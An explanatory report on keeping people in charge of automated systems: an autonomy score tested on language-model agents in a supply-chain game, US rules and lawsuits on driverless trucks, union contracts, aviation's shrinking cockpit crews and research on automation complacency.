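The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and a company chooses them to suit its risks. With equal weights, an agent that creates 60% of its tasks and consults someone on 20% scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. An agent that creates 40% of its tasks and never consults anyone also scores 0.7, though most companies would want to watch this second agent more closely. The score also counts a €50 order the same as a €50,000 one. It is therefore more useful for spotting changes in one agent than for comparing different agents, and the company should track the score's two parts separately.

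The researchers tried the score in the beer distribution game, with language models running a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer for ten simulated weeks. Each company paid €1 a week for every unit in stock and €2 for every unit it owed a customer. Across 240 runs, they varied one company's instructions at a time, from seeking approval for everything to working alone, and gave the other three a middle setting.

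A 0.1 higher autonomy score was associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor, whose average cost was €211, and about €7 higher for the retailer, whose average was €157. Costs also fell with autonomy at the factory and rose with it at the wholesaler, but those results could easily be due to chance. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that companies far from the customer face more uncertainty and gain more from an agent's own planning, while a retailer's agent may overreact to the demand it sees directly and may need closer human oversight.

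The game could not test that last suggestion, because the "person" the agents consulted was a simple function that approved every request. It could not correct a bad order or supply news of a festival. The scores also clustered near the top, averaging 0.83, so a few low-scoring runs strongly influenced the estimates.

The agents also did badly at every level of autonomy. On average the retailer met only 29% of demand, against a target of at least 95%. Part of the shortfall looks unavoidable, since the retailer started with 16 units, customers wanted 32 in the first four weeks, and an order took at least four weeks to arrive. To learn whether a planner improves an agent's orders, a company would have to use real planners and apply their changes in some shops but not in others.

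## Laws, liability and labour agreements that keep people in place

Planners can learn to trust a forecast within months, but laws written for human operators stay in force until someone changes them. Union agreements and truck makers' terms can also keep people in their jobs after a machine could replace them. American trucking is a well-documented example, because a driverless truck that breaks down cannot put out the warning triangles that federal rules require.

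### The triangle rule

Under US rules dating from 1972, a driver who stops a truck on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than traffic must switch on the hazard lights and put out warning devices within ten minutes. Typically, one triangle goes about 10 feet from the truck, another 100 feet behind it and a third 100 feet in front. A separate rule requires most outside lights to stay steadily lit, so a truck maker could not simply fit flashing lamps to replace the triangles.

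In January 2023, Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) for an exemption to let Level 4 trucks use flashing amber beacons on the cab. FMCSA, which regulates interstate trucking, may grant an exemption only if the result is likely to be at least as safe as following the rule.

The companies submitted two studies. In one, sponsored by Waymo, 48 people drove past stopped trucks on a test track in Virginia. In the other, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded to beacons or triangles.

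FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024 and gave its reasons in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024). In Aurora's study, slightly more vehicles responded to the beacons overall, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road shape and light. Aurora had tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes in total. In the Waymo study, 9 of 12 drivers noticed and recognised the truck with beacons at a curve in daylight, while all 12 did with triangles.

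The result at the curve is weaker than it looks. If the two devices were equally visible and 3 of the 24 drivers missed the truck, all three would be in the beacon group about 11% of the time. A stronger objection was that neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so motorists may have been reacting to the truck itself. The companies also requested the exemption for every Level 4 operator and for any beacon layout "of similar effectiveness", which FMCSA considered too vague to monitor.

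Aurora sued in January 2025, calling the refusal arbitrary. Its president argued in *Standing Up for Safety* (Fisher, 2025) that no research had shown that warning triangles improve safety, and that passing vehicles had killed truck drivers who were putting them out. Aurora had a point, because the law required it to match a level of safety that nobody had measured.

### A different answer from the same studies

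In October 2025, FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver, the longest the law allows, and Aurora moved to drop its lawsuit. Other Level 4 carriers could join by certifying that they met the conditions, and Kodiak did. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) limited the trucks mainly to Interstate highways and barred them from carrying hazardous materials or pulling double trailers. The warning beacons needed a backup power source, and carriers had to report within five days any crash that occurred while the beacons were on or should have been on.

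FMCSA kept renewing the waiver. In a letter to Aurora, FMCSA (2026) explained that Interstates have fewer sharp curves and crests, and that beacons and triangles had differed by less than 0.4 percent on straight roads. It also noted that the safety benefit of triangles was unknown, and concluded that the two 2022 studies gave reasonable support for beacons.

The narrower terms addressed several of the agency's earlier objections, but the studies still included no comparison with an unmarked truck. A change of policy probably mattered too, since the new administration had taken office in January 2025 promising to remove regulatory barriers to automated vehicles.

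The waiver period added some evidence that the beacons work but little that they prevent crashes. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption From Aurora* (2026) describes the first three months, in which 34 trucks covered over 500,000 miles and used their beacons for nearly ten hours without a crash or a fault. By the rule of three, which divides three by the exposure, ten hours without a crash rule out only rates above about one crash per three hours of beacon use.

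In October 2026, FMCSA replaced the waiver with an exemption that lasts until 7 October 2031. The beacons must now come on within five minutes, half the time a human driver has to place triangles, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir* (2026). Carriers must notify the agency before using the exemption, report crashes and file annual reports on faults. Infobae also reports that the agency had reviewed studies in which motorists began braking or changing lanes farther from a truck with beacons than from one with triangles.

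More than 400 people and organisations had commented. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who run their own trucks, asked what would happen if a truck lay on its side, its power failed, or a hill hid the cab. FMCSA replied that triangles also fall over and that an injured driver may never place them. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports that the agency had no data showing that beacons fail more often.

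That is a fair reply, but a lack of data had counted against Aurora in 2024, and in 2026 it counted against OOIDA instead. The approval would be easier to defend if the agency had first required a larger study with an unmarked truck as the baseline. Such a study would not have taken long, since tens of thousands of cars pass a busy stretch of Interstate each day.

Land Line reported that the Truck Safety Coalition called the exemption "regulatory malpractice". The group had already objected in 2023 that highly automated trucks were running on public roads without performance standards, permits or reporting requirements, according to FreightWaves' *Safety groups oppose roadside warning exemption for driverless trucks*. The exemption gave opponents a rare chance to contest driverless trucks in a formal federal process, so they used it to raise objections that better warning lamps would not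 resolve.

A van driver who hauls freight in Texas also challenged the earlier waivers in court, arguing that disabled driverless trucks endangered lighter vehicles. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the waiver while it considered the case.

### What the rule held back

Aurora began driverless deliveries more than five months before the waiver of the triangle rule, so Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) overstates the rule's effect in calling it a de facto ban on autonomous trucking. Aurora had told Axios that it could comply by having a person drive closely behind each truck (*Autonomous trucking company sues over 1970s safety rules*, 2025).

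That would work for a handful of trucks but would defeat the purpose of a large fleet. Stationing crews along the road would be little better, because a crew that must arrive within ten minutes at 60 miles an hour can cover only 20 miles of highway, ten in each direction. The 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix would need 50 crews, compared with five for ordinary breakdowns.

Observers stayed in Aurora's Peterbilts, as Paccar had asked, after the waiver took effect in October 2025, and Aurora ran no trucks without observers until July 2026. The rule therefore explains little about who rode in the first few trucks. It probably mattered more to expansion, because ordering hundreds of trucks is a large risk when the permission must be renewed every three months.

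Other rules assume a driver. In autumn 2026, the federal agency that sets vehicle standards proposed to stop requiring hand-operated turn signals and hazard lights in vehicles that only software can drive, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. Each such rule has to be changed separately, which takes time even when hardly anyone objects.

### Driving hours

To prevent crashes caused by fatigue, US rules allow truck drivers to drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, after which they must take 10 hours off. Most long-haul drivers are also limited to 70 working hours in eight days, a count they can reset by taking 34 hours off.

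Whether limits on driving time apply to a person in an automated truck depends on that person's duties. A specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck inspectors, explained in Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) that a safety driver must obey the limits but an observer in a Level 4 truck need not. Aurora told the magazine that its observers still follow the rules on working time because they hold commercial licences.

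A company has a reason to call the person in the seat an observer rather than a safety driver, because observers face fewer restrictions. An inspector would have to check what the person is told to do. Someone instructed to grab the wheel when something goes wrong is a safety driver, whatever their job title.

The limits on driving hours make long routes especially attractive to automate. On the 15-hour run from Fort Worth to Phoenix, a lone driver would drive for 11 hours, rest for 10 and drive another 4, arriving after 25 hours. Two drivers could take turns and arrive in about 15 hours, but the carrier would have to pay both. A driverless truck could make the trip in the same time with no driver to pay, and could then start back.

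Carriers have yet to gain much from trucks that can run for longer than a driver legally may. A lone driver who never waited at a loading dock could legally drive about 70 hours a week, or 4,200 miles at 60 miles an hour. By spring 2026, Aurora's trucks for Werner were covering just over 4,000 miles a week, which is close to that theoretical limit, though few drivers come near it. The larger gain would come from running a truck for 20 hours a day, but that depends on removing safety drivers, because a truck with one is limited by that person's hours.

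### Who answers for a crash

When a human truck driver causes a crash, the injured person can usually claim against both the driver and the carrier, which is liable for its employee's mistakes. Liability is less clear when several companies share control of the truck. Land Line reported that one member of the public who opposed Aurora's request asked whether the carrier, the truck manufacturer or the software company would be accountable.

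American law has no single answer for all states, but a court could look at each of them, and at anyone in the cab.

| Party | Possible ground for a claim | What the party might gain from a person aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the cab | Failing to watch or take over, if that was the job | Not applicable |
| Carrier | An employee's mistake, poor maintenance or a badly secured load | Someone to check the load and protect the scene |
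| Software company | A defect in the driving system, or careless testing | Someone to catch the system's errors or share the blame |
| Truck maker | A defect in the brakes, steering or other parts | Someone to notice a failing part, and proof of caution |

A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic law purposes. This helps decide who gets a ticket, but it does not settle who pays for an injury. Aurora owned its first driverless trucks, but Land Line reports that Charger Logistics has agreed to own and operate 500 trucks with Aurora's system. Carriers that own such trucks will want to know in advance which claims they are responsible for.

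The person supervising an automated system can be blamed for a crash even when a company designed the system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A company that keeps a safety driver may therefore gain both a second chance to avoid a crash and someone else to blame if one happens, and outsiders cannot easily separate these two benefits.

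Liability better explains why companies use safety drivers than why they use observers. A company can hardly blame an observer for not driving when it has said that driving was not the observer's job. There is also no public evidence that Paccar was thinking of lawsuits when it asked for an observer.

A truck maker can still have a financial reason to ask for an observer aboard, because the operator pays the observer's wage. Suppose an observer costs the operator $100,000 a year per truck and lowers the truck maker's expected claims by $5,000. The two companies together lose money, but the truck maker gains $5,000. The operator would spend less by promising to cover the extra claims instead, at an expected cost of $5,000. The truck maker may refuse if it doubts that a young operator could pay a very large verdict, or if it worries about its reputation, which the promise would not protect.

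### How Britain divides responsibility

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of this responsibility before a vehicle goes into use. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the Act calls for it to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its maker or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

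Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take control. While the vehicle drives itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other duties, such as insurance, and must take over if the vehicle signals them to with enough notice. Vehicles that travel without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator to oversee them and deal with breakdowns.

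A 2018 law governs civil claims. If an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured person doesn't have to prove whether a sensor, a brake or the software failed.

This arrangement weakens one reason for keeping a person aboard, because the company cannot pass the blame for the system's driving to a user-in-charge. Companies may still want someone aboard to help in an emergency. The protection also covers only authorised vehicles, so a safety driver in an ordinary trial can still be held responsible. The arrangement is largely untested, and in 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

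### Laws that would require a person

Some American politicians and unions want trucks to carry a person, however capable the automated system is. In 2025 Nevada's Senate passed SB 395, a bill that would have required a trained human operator in commercial vehicles weighing over 26,000 pounds, but it failed in the state's Assembly, according to Hayek (2026), *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, supported the bill. In 2024 California's governor vetoed another Teamsters-backed bill, which would have effectively banned driverless trucks, and the union also lobbied for bans in New York and Washington State, according to Lockridge (2025), *Aurora Autonomous Trucks Are Delivering Without a Driver*.

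The federal exemption bars states from enforcing conflicting rules on warning devices against interstate trucks operating under it. It probably would not override a state law that required an operator for other reasons, so a company planning a route through several states must still track legislation in each one.

The Teamsters' case is about both safety and jobs. A union leader told Nevada's lawmakers in 2025 that companies wanted to replace union members with "dangerous and inferior technology". Both concerns can be sincere. Truck drivers share the road with autonomous trucks and know what goes wrong there, and they also stand to lose their work, as flight engineers did when airlines removed them from the cockpit. Aurora and Kodiak have money at stake too, so having an interest in the outcome does not by itself discredit either side.

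The warning-device dispute shows why it is better to examine arguments on their merits. FMCSA's own staff found in 2024 that the data gave some support to OOIDA's worry about curves. The Institute for Safer Trucking and the National Fraternal Order of Police, neither of which sells trucks, supported the companies' first request. The institute was concerned about the danger to drivers who walk along the road to place triangles. Keeping a driver in the truck exposes that driver to this danger, which the beacons remove.

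The Truck Safety Coalition has also opposed a request from a different supplier of warning devices, whose product would have covered trucks with human drivers. The American Trucking Associations, the carriers' trade group, opposed it too, although it had backed Aurora, according to FreightWaves' *ATA, safety groups slam driverless truck warning system*. Both groups asked for better data, which suggests that demands for proof in this field are not simply a pretext for protecting jobs.

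Lawmakers who require a human operator for safety reasons could state what evidence would end the requirement. They might require an operator until a fleet had driven a set distance with fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same roads, or only in conditions the company had not yet tested. A permanent requirement is harder to justify on safety grounds, because it would apply even to a truck that crashed a tenth as often as human drivers. It might still be justified as a way to protect drivers' incomes, but lawmakers should then compare it with paying for retraining or early retirement, which would not require someone to sit in every cab.

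### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024 in a dispute over pay and automation. Its members approved a six-year contract in February 2025 that runs until 30 September 2030.

The contract bars fully automated terminals and equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may introduce partly automated equipment only through an agreed process that covers staffing. Accounts of the deal in early 2025 said new semi-automated cranes would bring additional union jobs.

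Staffing terms that allow automation can still remove the reason for it. For each section, an employer compares the saving in wages with the cost of the equipment. In the earlier example, the drivers of a manual yard crane cost €250,000 a year. If one remote operator can supervise four automated cranes, the wage bill falls to €62,500 per crane, a saving of €187,500. If the contract requires one operator for each crane, that saving disappears.

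Dockworkers on the Pacific coast belong to a different union, which accepted employers' right to automate in 2008 in return for other benefits. Automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach followed. The same equipment can therefore be lawful and profitable in one American port and unavailable in another. The union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts did not need a safety argument to win its agreement, which is likely to keep people in place and automation partial until at least 2030, however well the cranes perform.

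### Ships without a crew aboard

The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and other shipping treaties assume a master and crew on board. A government can allow a crewless ship in its own waters, but a ship that sails between countries needs rules that the ports at both ends accept.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Under the timetable it revised in 2025, a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026, followed by a period to learn from its use. A mandatory version is due for adoption by July 2030 and would take effect in January 2032. Until then, shipowners need permission from individual governments.

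The IMO's working groups have agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it and able to intervene, but need not be on board. One master may be responsible for several ships at once under certain conditions. A shipping company could therefore remove the whole crew but would still have to name a person responsible for the voyage.

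## How airline cockpits went from five crew to two

Shipping regulators are still deciding how a ship may sail without a crew aboard, and airlines have argued over a similar question for about 90 years. On a long flight in the 1950s, five people might work in the cockpit: a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Today's airliners need two pilots.

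The number of crew did not fall steadily. The chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) starts in 1931, when most American airliners flew with a single pilot. Two pilots became normal in 1933. Pan American then began carrying a mechanic on some aircraft to make repairs in flight and at remote airfields, and this job became that of flight engineer. In 1948, after a series of accidents, the US government required a flight engineer on every airliner certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds, so some crews grew from two to three.

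### Which equipment replaced whom

Long-distance radio once used Morse code, which took training and much of one person's attention. As voice radio improved, pilots could talk to controllers themselves, and airlines stopped carrying radio operators. People still did the talking, but voice radio made it easy enough for pilots to do alongside their other work.

The navigator worked out the aircraft's position over the ocean from the stars and radio signals. Doppler radar, which measures speed over the ground from reflected radio waves, took over part of this job. Inertial navigation, which spread through long-haul fleets from about 1970, took over most of the rest. It tracks position by adding up every acceleration since takeoff, so it needs no outside signal.

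The flight engineer sat at a side panel and managed the fuel, electrical power, cabin pressure and engines. Designers first made these systems simpler and more automatic, then in the early 1980s added electronic displays that monitored the engines and other systems and alerted the pilots to anything that needed attention.

| Date | Equipment | What it took over | Post that went |
|---|---|---|---|
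| 1930s | Autopilot | Holding course and height | None |
| 1940s and 1950s | Long-range voice radio | Morse code | Radio operator |
| 1960s and 1970s | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation | Finding the aircraft's position | Navigator |
| 1965 | Automatic landing, first used with passengers on a British Trident | The touchdown | None |
| 1982 | Flight management computer and electronic system displays on the Boeing 767 | Planning the flight path; watching the engines | Flight engineer, on new types |
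| 1988 | Fly-by-wire protections on the Airbus A320 | Blocking commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft | None |

The autopilot, automatic landing and fly-by-wire protections automated parts of the pilots' work, but none of them removed a pilot. Pilots still had to choose the route, talk to controllers and take over when the automation disconnected, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A crew post disappeared only when so little of its work was left that the pilots could take it on. The dispute over the flight engineer was mainly about how much they could safely take on.

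### The fight over the third seat

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, replaced the 80,000-pound threshold with a judgment of the crew's workload in each new design. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Certification set the minimum crew, but union contracts often determined how many people airlines actually used. United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 and had to fly it with three people in the cockpit until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly its 737s with two because its routes had light traffic and fair weather. In 1973 another arbitrator required three at Wien, an Alaskan airline whose conditions were more like United's. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and the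 dispute lasted until 1979, when a presidential board got the pilots to accept the smaller crew.

The same aircraft flew with two or three people in the cockpit, depending on the weather, the traffic and the contract. Similarly, only some makes of the Texas trucks carry observers.

Jobs were at stake as well as safety. Pilots and flight engineers belonged to different unions, which fought over who should occupy the third seat. When the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9, for two pilots in August 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected strongly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, the government averted a walkout in March 1981 by reaching an agreement with the union. President Reagan then appointed a task force, which had 120 days to do its work. Its members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant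 General Howard Leaf of the US Air Force.

### The 1981 task force

The task force's three members held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits on dozens of flights and had their staff analyse 230 accidents at American airlines from 1971 to 1980. The task force called 74 of the accidents crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
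|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. Crews of three do better in the last row. The ratio of the two rates suggests that their flights averaged about 1.8 hours, against 0.9 hours for crews of two, and most of the extra time was uneventful cruising. Accidents per departure are a fairer measure than accidents per flight hour because most accidents happen near airports.

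The task force found the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded from this that crews of two were at least as safe, but the data do not support so strong a claim. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with crews of two and 51 with crews of three. With counts that small, the true rate per departure for crews of two could have been anywhere from about half the rate for crews of three to nearly 40% higher. The two groups of aircraft also differed in size and routes.

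Other evidence pointed both ways. In voluntary reports to NASA, crews of two had a significantly higher rate of straying from their assigned altitude than crews of three, though the analysts often had to infer the crew size from the account. In near collisions that crews of three saw in time and reported, the third person spotted the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, about what one would expect if all three were equally watchful. This weakens the manufacturers' argument that the engineer could barely see out, though the pilots might have seen the aircraft a moment later anyway. The third person warned the pilot of a deviation from the correct flight path in only two of 12 approach and landing accidents with crews of three.

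ALPA wanted each new aircraft tested in a realistic simulator with both two-person and three-person crews. The task force refused, arguing that differences in training and personality would hide any effect of crew size. That may have been true of a small experiment, but the refusal left the task force without a direct comparison. It relied on accident records, pilots' opinions and the manufacturer's count of the tasks a pilot had to do in each phase of flight. The count did not measure mental workload.

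The 1981 US presidential task force on crew size concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. It expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification. Four decades of airline flying with two pilots have since supported the conclusion, although training, engines and collision warnings also improved over that period.

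The decision mattered commercially because Eastern Air Lines, the 757's launch customer, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member. Flight engineers stayed on many older aircraft until airlines retired the planes. FedEx instead rebuilt the cockpits of some DC-10 freighters for two pilots. Aurora likewise removed its observers by bringing in a new truck.

### One pilot in cruise

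Airbus and Dassault, a French maker of business jets, have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and treats flying a whole trip with one pilot as a possible later stage. According to Travel Tomorrow, the two companies applied between 2019 and 2022.

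Very long flights now carry extra pilots so that two can always be on duty. If one pilot could be on duty alone during cruise, two might be enough for some of these flights. Airbus says this would help crews organise their time in the cockpit better. Supporters also cite a shortage of pilots.

European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would let one pilot fly alone for two to two and a half hours, long enough for the other to fall into deep sleep.

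EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study combined reviews of earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate that having one pilot on duty would be as safe as having two.

In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that the colleague in the next seat had fallen ill. A pilot can see a colleague sweating or closing their eyes, and can ask a question. Cameras and heart monitors are less accurate, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired. Software that looks for illogical commands has little to check in cruise, when hours may pass without a command. Cabin crew could look in regularly, but they would probably notice later than a second pilot.

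If an engine failed or a storm hit while one pilot slept, the other would have to do work that two people now share. People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the sleeping pilot could not safely take over at once. An airliner covers about 500 kilometres in 35 minutes. A trial procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or joining decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants struggled to follow it. Several thought it unrealistic, particularly if the woken pilot was the captain.

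Pilots would have more chances to sleep, but Rutten and colleagues could not determine whether they would be better rested overall. The pilot on duty would have to stay strapped in for the whole period, although healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

**Cross-checking.** In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. It went uncorrected until the other pilot came back and they worked through the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no general replacement for a second person's judgement.

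The simulator evidence is limited. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire no worse after an interrupted rest, but there were few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Manufacturers had also withheld details of the systems they planned to offer, so the study mostly assessed the proposal against today's cockpits.

The study required stronger evidence than the 1981 task force, which approved crews of two after finding no clear difference between them and crews of three. In 2025, the lack of proof that one pilot was as safe as two was enough to hold back the change. The stricter standard is reasonable because crews of two had made more than 19 million departures by 1981, while airlines have no comparable record of one pilot flying a large jet alone for hours.

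Rutten and colleagues also expect no economic benefit if the limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are, while airlines would still have to pay for new training and equipment.

### Where the proposal stands

EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA says it now wants a "smart cockpit" that can lighten the workload and detect a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, and it wants to see the new systems work on flights with two pilots before it considers a smaller crew. Aurora took the same cautious approach with safety drivers, and EASA's plan shares its weakness, because flights with two alert pilots will include few cases in which the system alone prevents an accident.

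Unions oppose the idea outright. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign by ALPA and the international pilots' federation to keep two pilots on every passenger flight. "One pilot means no backup," said Sara Nelson, who chairs the ITF's aviation section, in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. ALPA made a similar case for the third crew member in 1981, and later experience did not support it. Its present case is stronger because independent researchers have found the same gaps. Removing the second pilot would also remove the last backup, whereas removing the third crew member still left a spare pilot.

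In September 2026 the FAA stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of lighter Citations also flown by one. This offers a little evidence that removing a person from a cockpit laid out for two is riskier than designing the cockpit for one, but it does not show what a second pilot adds, because both groups flew alone. The FAA also found that most exemption holders had ignored its requests or broken its conditions.

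### Cargo aircraft with a pilot on the ground

Small freight aircraft often fly with one pilot already, so moving that pilot to the ground leaves nobody aboard. This is aviation's closest equivalent to a driverless truck. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small propeller aircraft widely used for parcels, with nobody aboard while a pilot supervised from the ground. This test flight does not show that a regular freight service of this kind was running by 2026.

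The radio link to a remote pilot may fail, so the aircraft must be able to finish the flight and land by itself. It must also avoid other aircraft without a pilot on board to see them. Automatic landing has existed since 1965, but the usual systems depend on radio beams from the runway, which many small airfields lack. Removing passengers means an accident would kill fewer people on board, though not fewer on the ground. It may also weaken public opposition. The unions refer to passenger aircraft in their campaign, but the resolution behind it covers all commercial air transport, including cargo.

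### How far the comparison with trucks holds

Aviation is evidence that people stay after machines take over parts of their work. It is weaker evidence about how long they should stay, or how well a person in a truck would serve as a backup.

The FAA certifies each aircraft design, including its minimum crew, before any airline may use it, whereas Aurora decided for itself when its driverless truck was ready. A single national decision can be slow, but it makes the evidence easier to contest, as ALPA did with the DC-9-80. American trucking has hundreds of thousands of carriers, so lessons from one carrier's near miss may never reach the others. Pilots have long been able to report their own errors to NASA, and the task force could draw on those reports, though they were incomplete. A driverless truck can record far more than a pilot remembers, but the company decides what to do with the data.

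Every reduction in airliner crews so far has left two trained pilots who check each other. A safety driver in an automated truck usually has no one to check their work, so the good record of two-pilot crews is weak evidence of how well one person can supervise the truck. Removing that driver leaves the truck with no crew, a step airlines have not attempted.

However, a truck that fails can often stop on the shoulder, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Highway traffic is harder to predict than controlled airspace, and other road users are only a few metres away. But most of the problems that have stalled the single-pilot proposal come from relying on one person to stay healthy and alert for hours, and a Level 4 truck with an empty cab does not depend on such a person. Aviation's reluctance to go below two pilots is therefore a stronger warning against relying on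 one tired supervisor than against having no one in the cab.

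## Why people monitor reliable machines poorly

Even a rested and conscientious person makes a poor backup for a machine that hardly ever fails. The person spends nearly all the time watching it work, and tends to pay less attention the longer nothing goes wrong. This is a problem for a gradual handover, because the job of the person a company keeps as backup gets harder as the system improves.

### Bainbridge's ironies

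In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the remaining people more important and their work more difficult. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes. Designers of such plants tend to see operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and must also watch the automated part and take over if it fails.

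Bainbridge drew on studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In those studies, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings regularly doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

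Checking a computer's decisions is also difficult because companies usually install the computer to decide better or faster than a person can. Bainbridge called this kind of checking an impossible task. If software plans routes for 300 trucks by comparing millions of combinations, the dispatcher can't redo the calculation before the trucks leave. The dispatcher can only judge whether the plan looks acceptable, and an odd-looking plan may be a mistake or a clever solution.

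Taking over suddenly is no easier than monitoring, because the person starts without a feel for what the process is doing. In plants that people ran by hand, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. A driver using an SAE Level 3 system may get only several seconds' notice.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose thieves are taking bottled water from the warehouse, and the ordering software orders more as stock falls. The shelves stay full, and the planner sees nothing wrong until the losses are large. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, which here would mean alerting the planner when orders rise faster than sales.

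Bainbridge also described the job as very boring but very responsible. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. The half-hour limit on attention applies to displays on which almost nothing happens. A safety driver on a Texas highway sees traffic constantly, so their attention may last longer, although hardly anything they see requires action.

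### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two ways of relying too much on a machine. Complacency is checking an automated system less when it has usually worked. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice without adequate checking, and researchers often extend the term to missing a problem because the system did not point it out. If software recommends a carrier whose insurance has lapsed and the clerk books it, that is an error of commission. If the software fails to flag a late truck and the clerk does nothing, that is an error of omission.

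In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A company therefore cannot assume that adding a second approver or telling staff to be careful will solve the problem.

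Much of this account goes back to an experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

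The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the routine's failures. For some of them reliability was constantly low, so people may become complacent when reliability is steady as well as when it is high.

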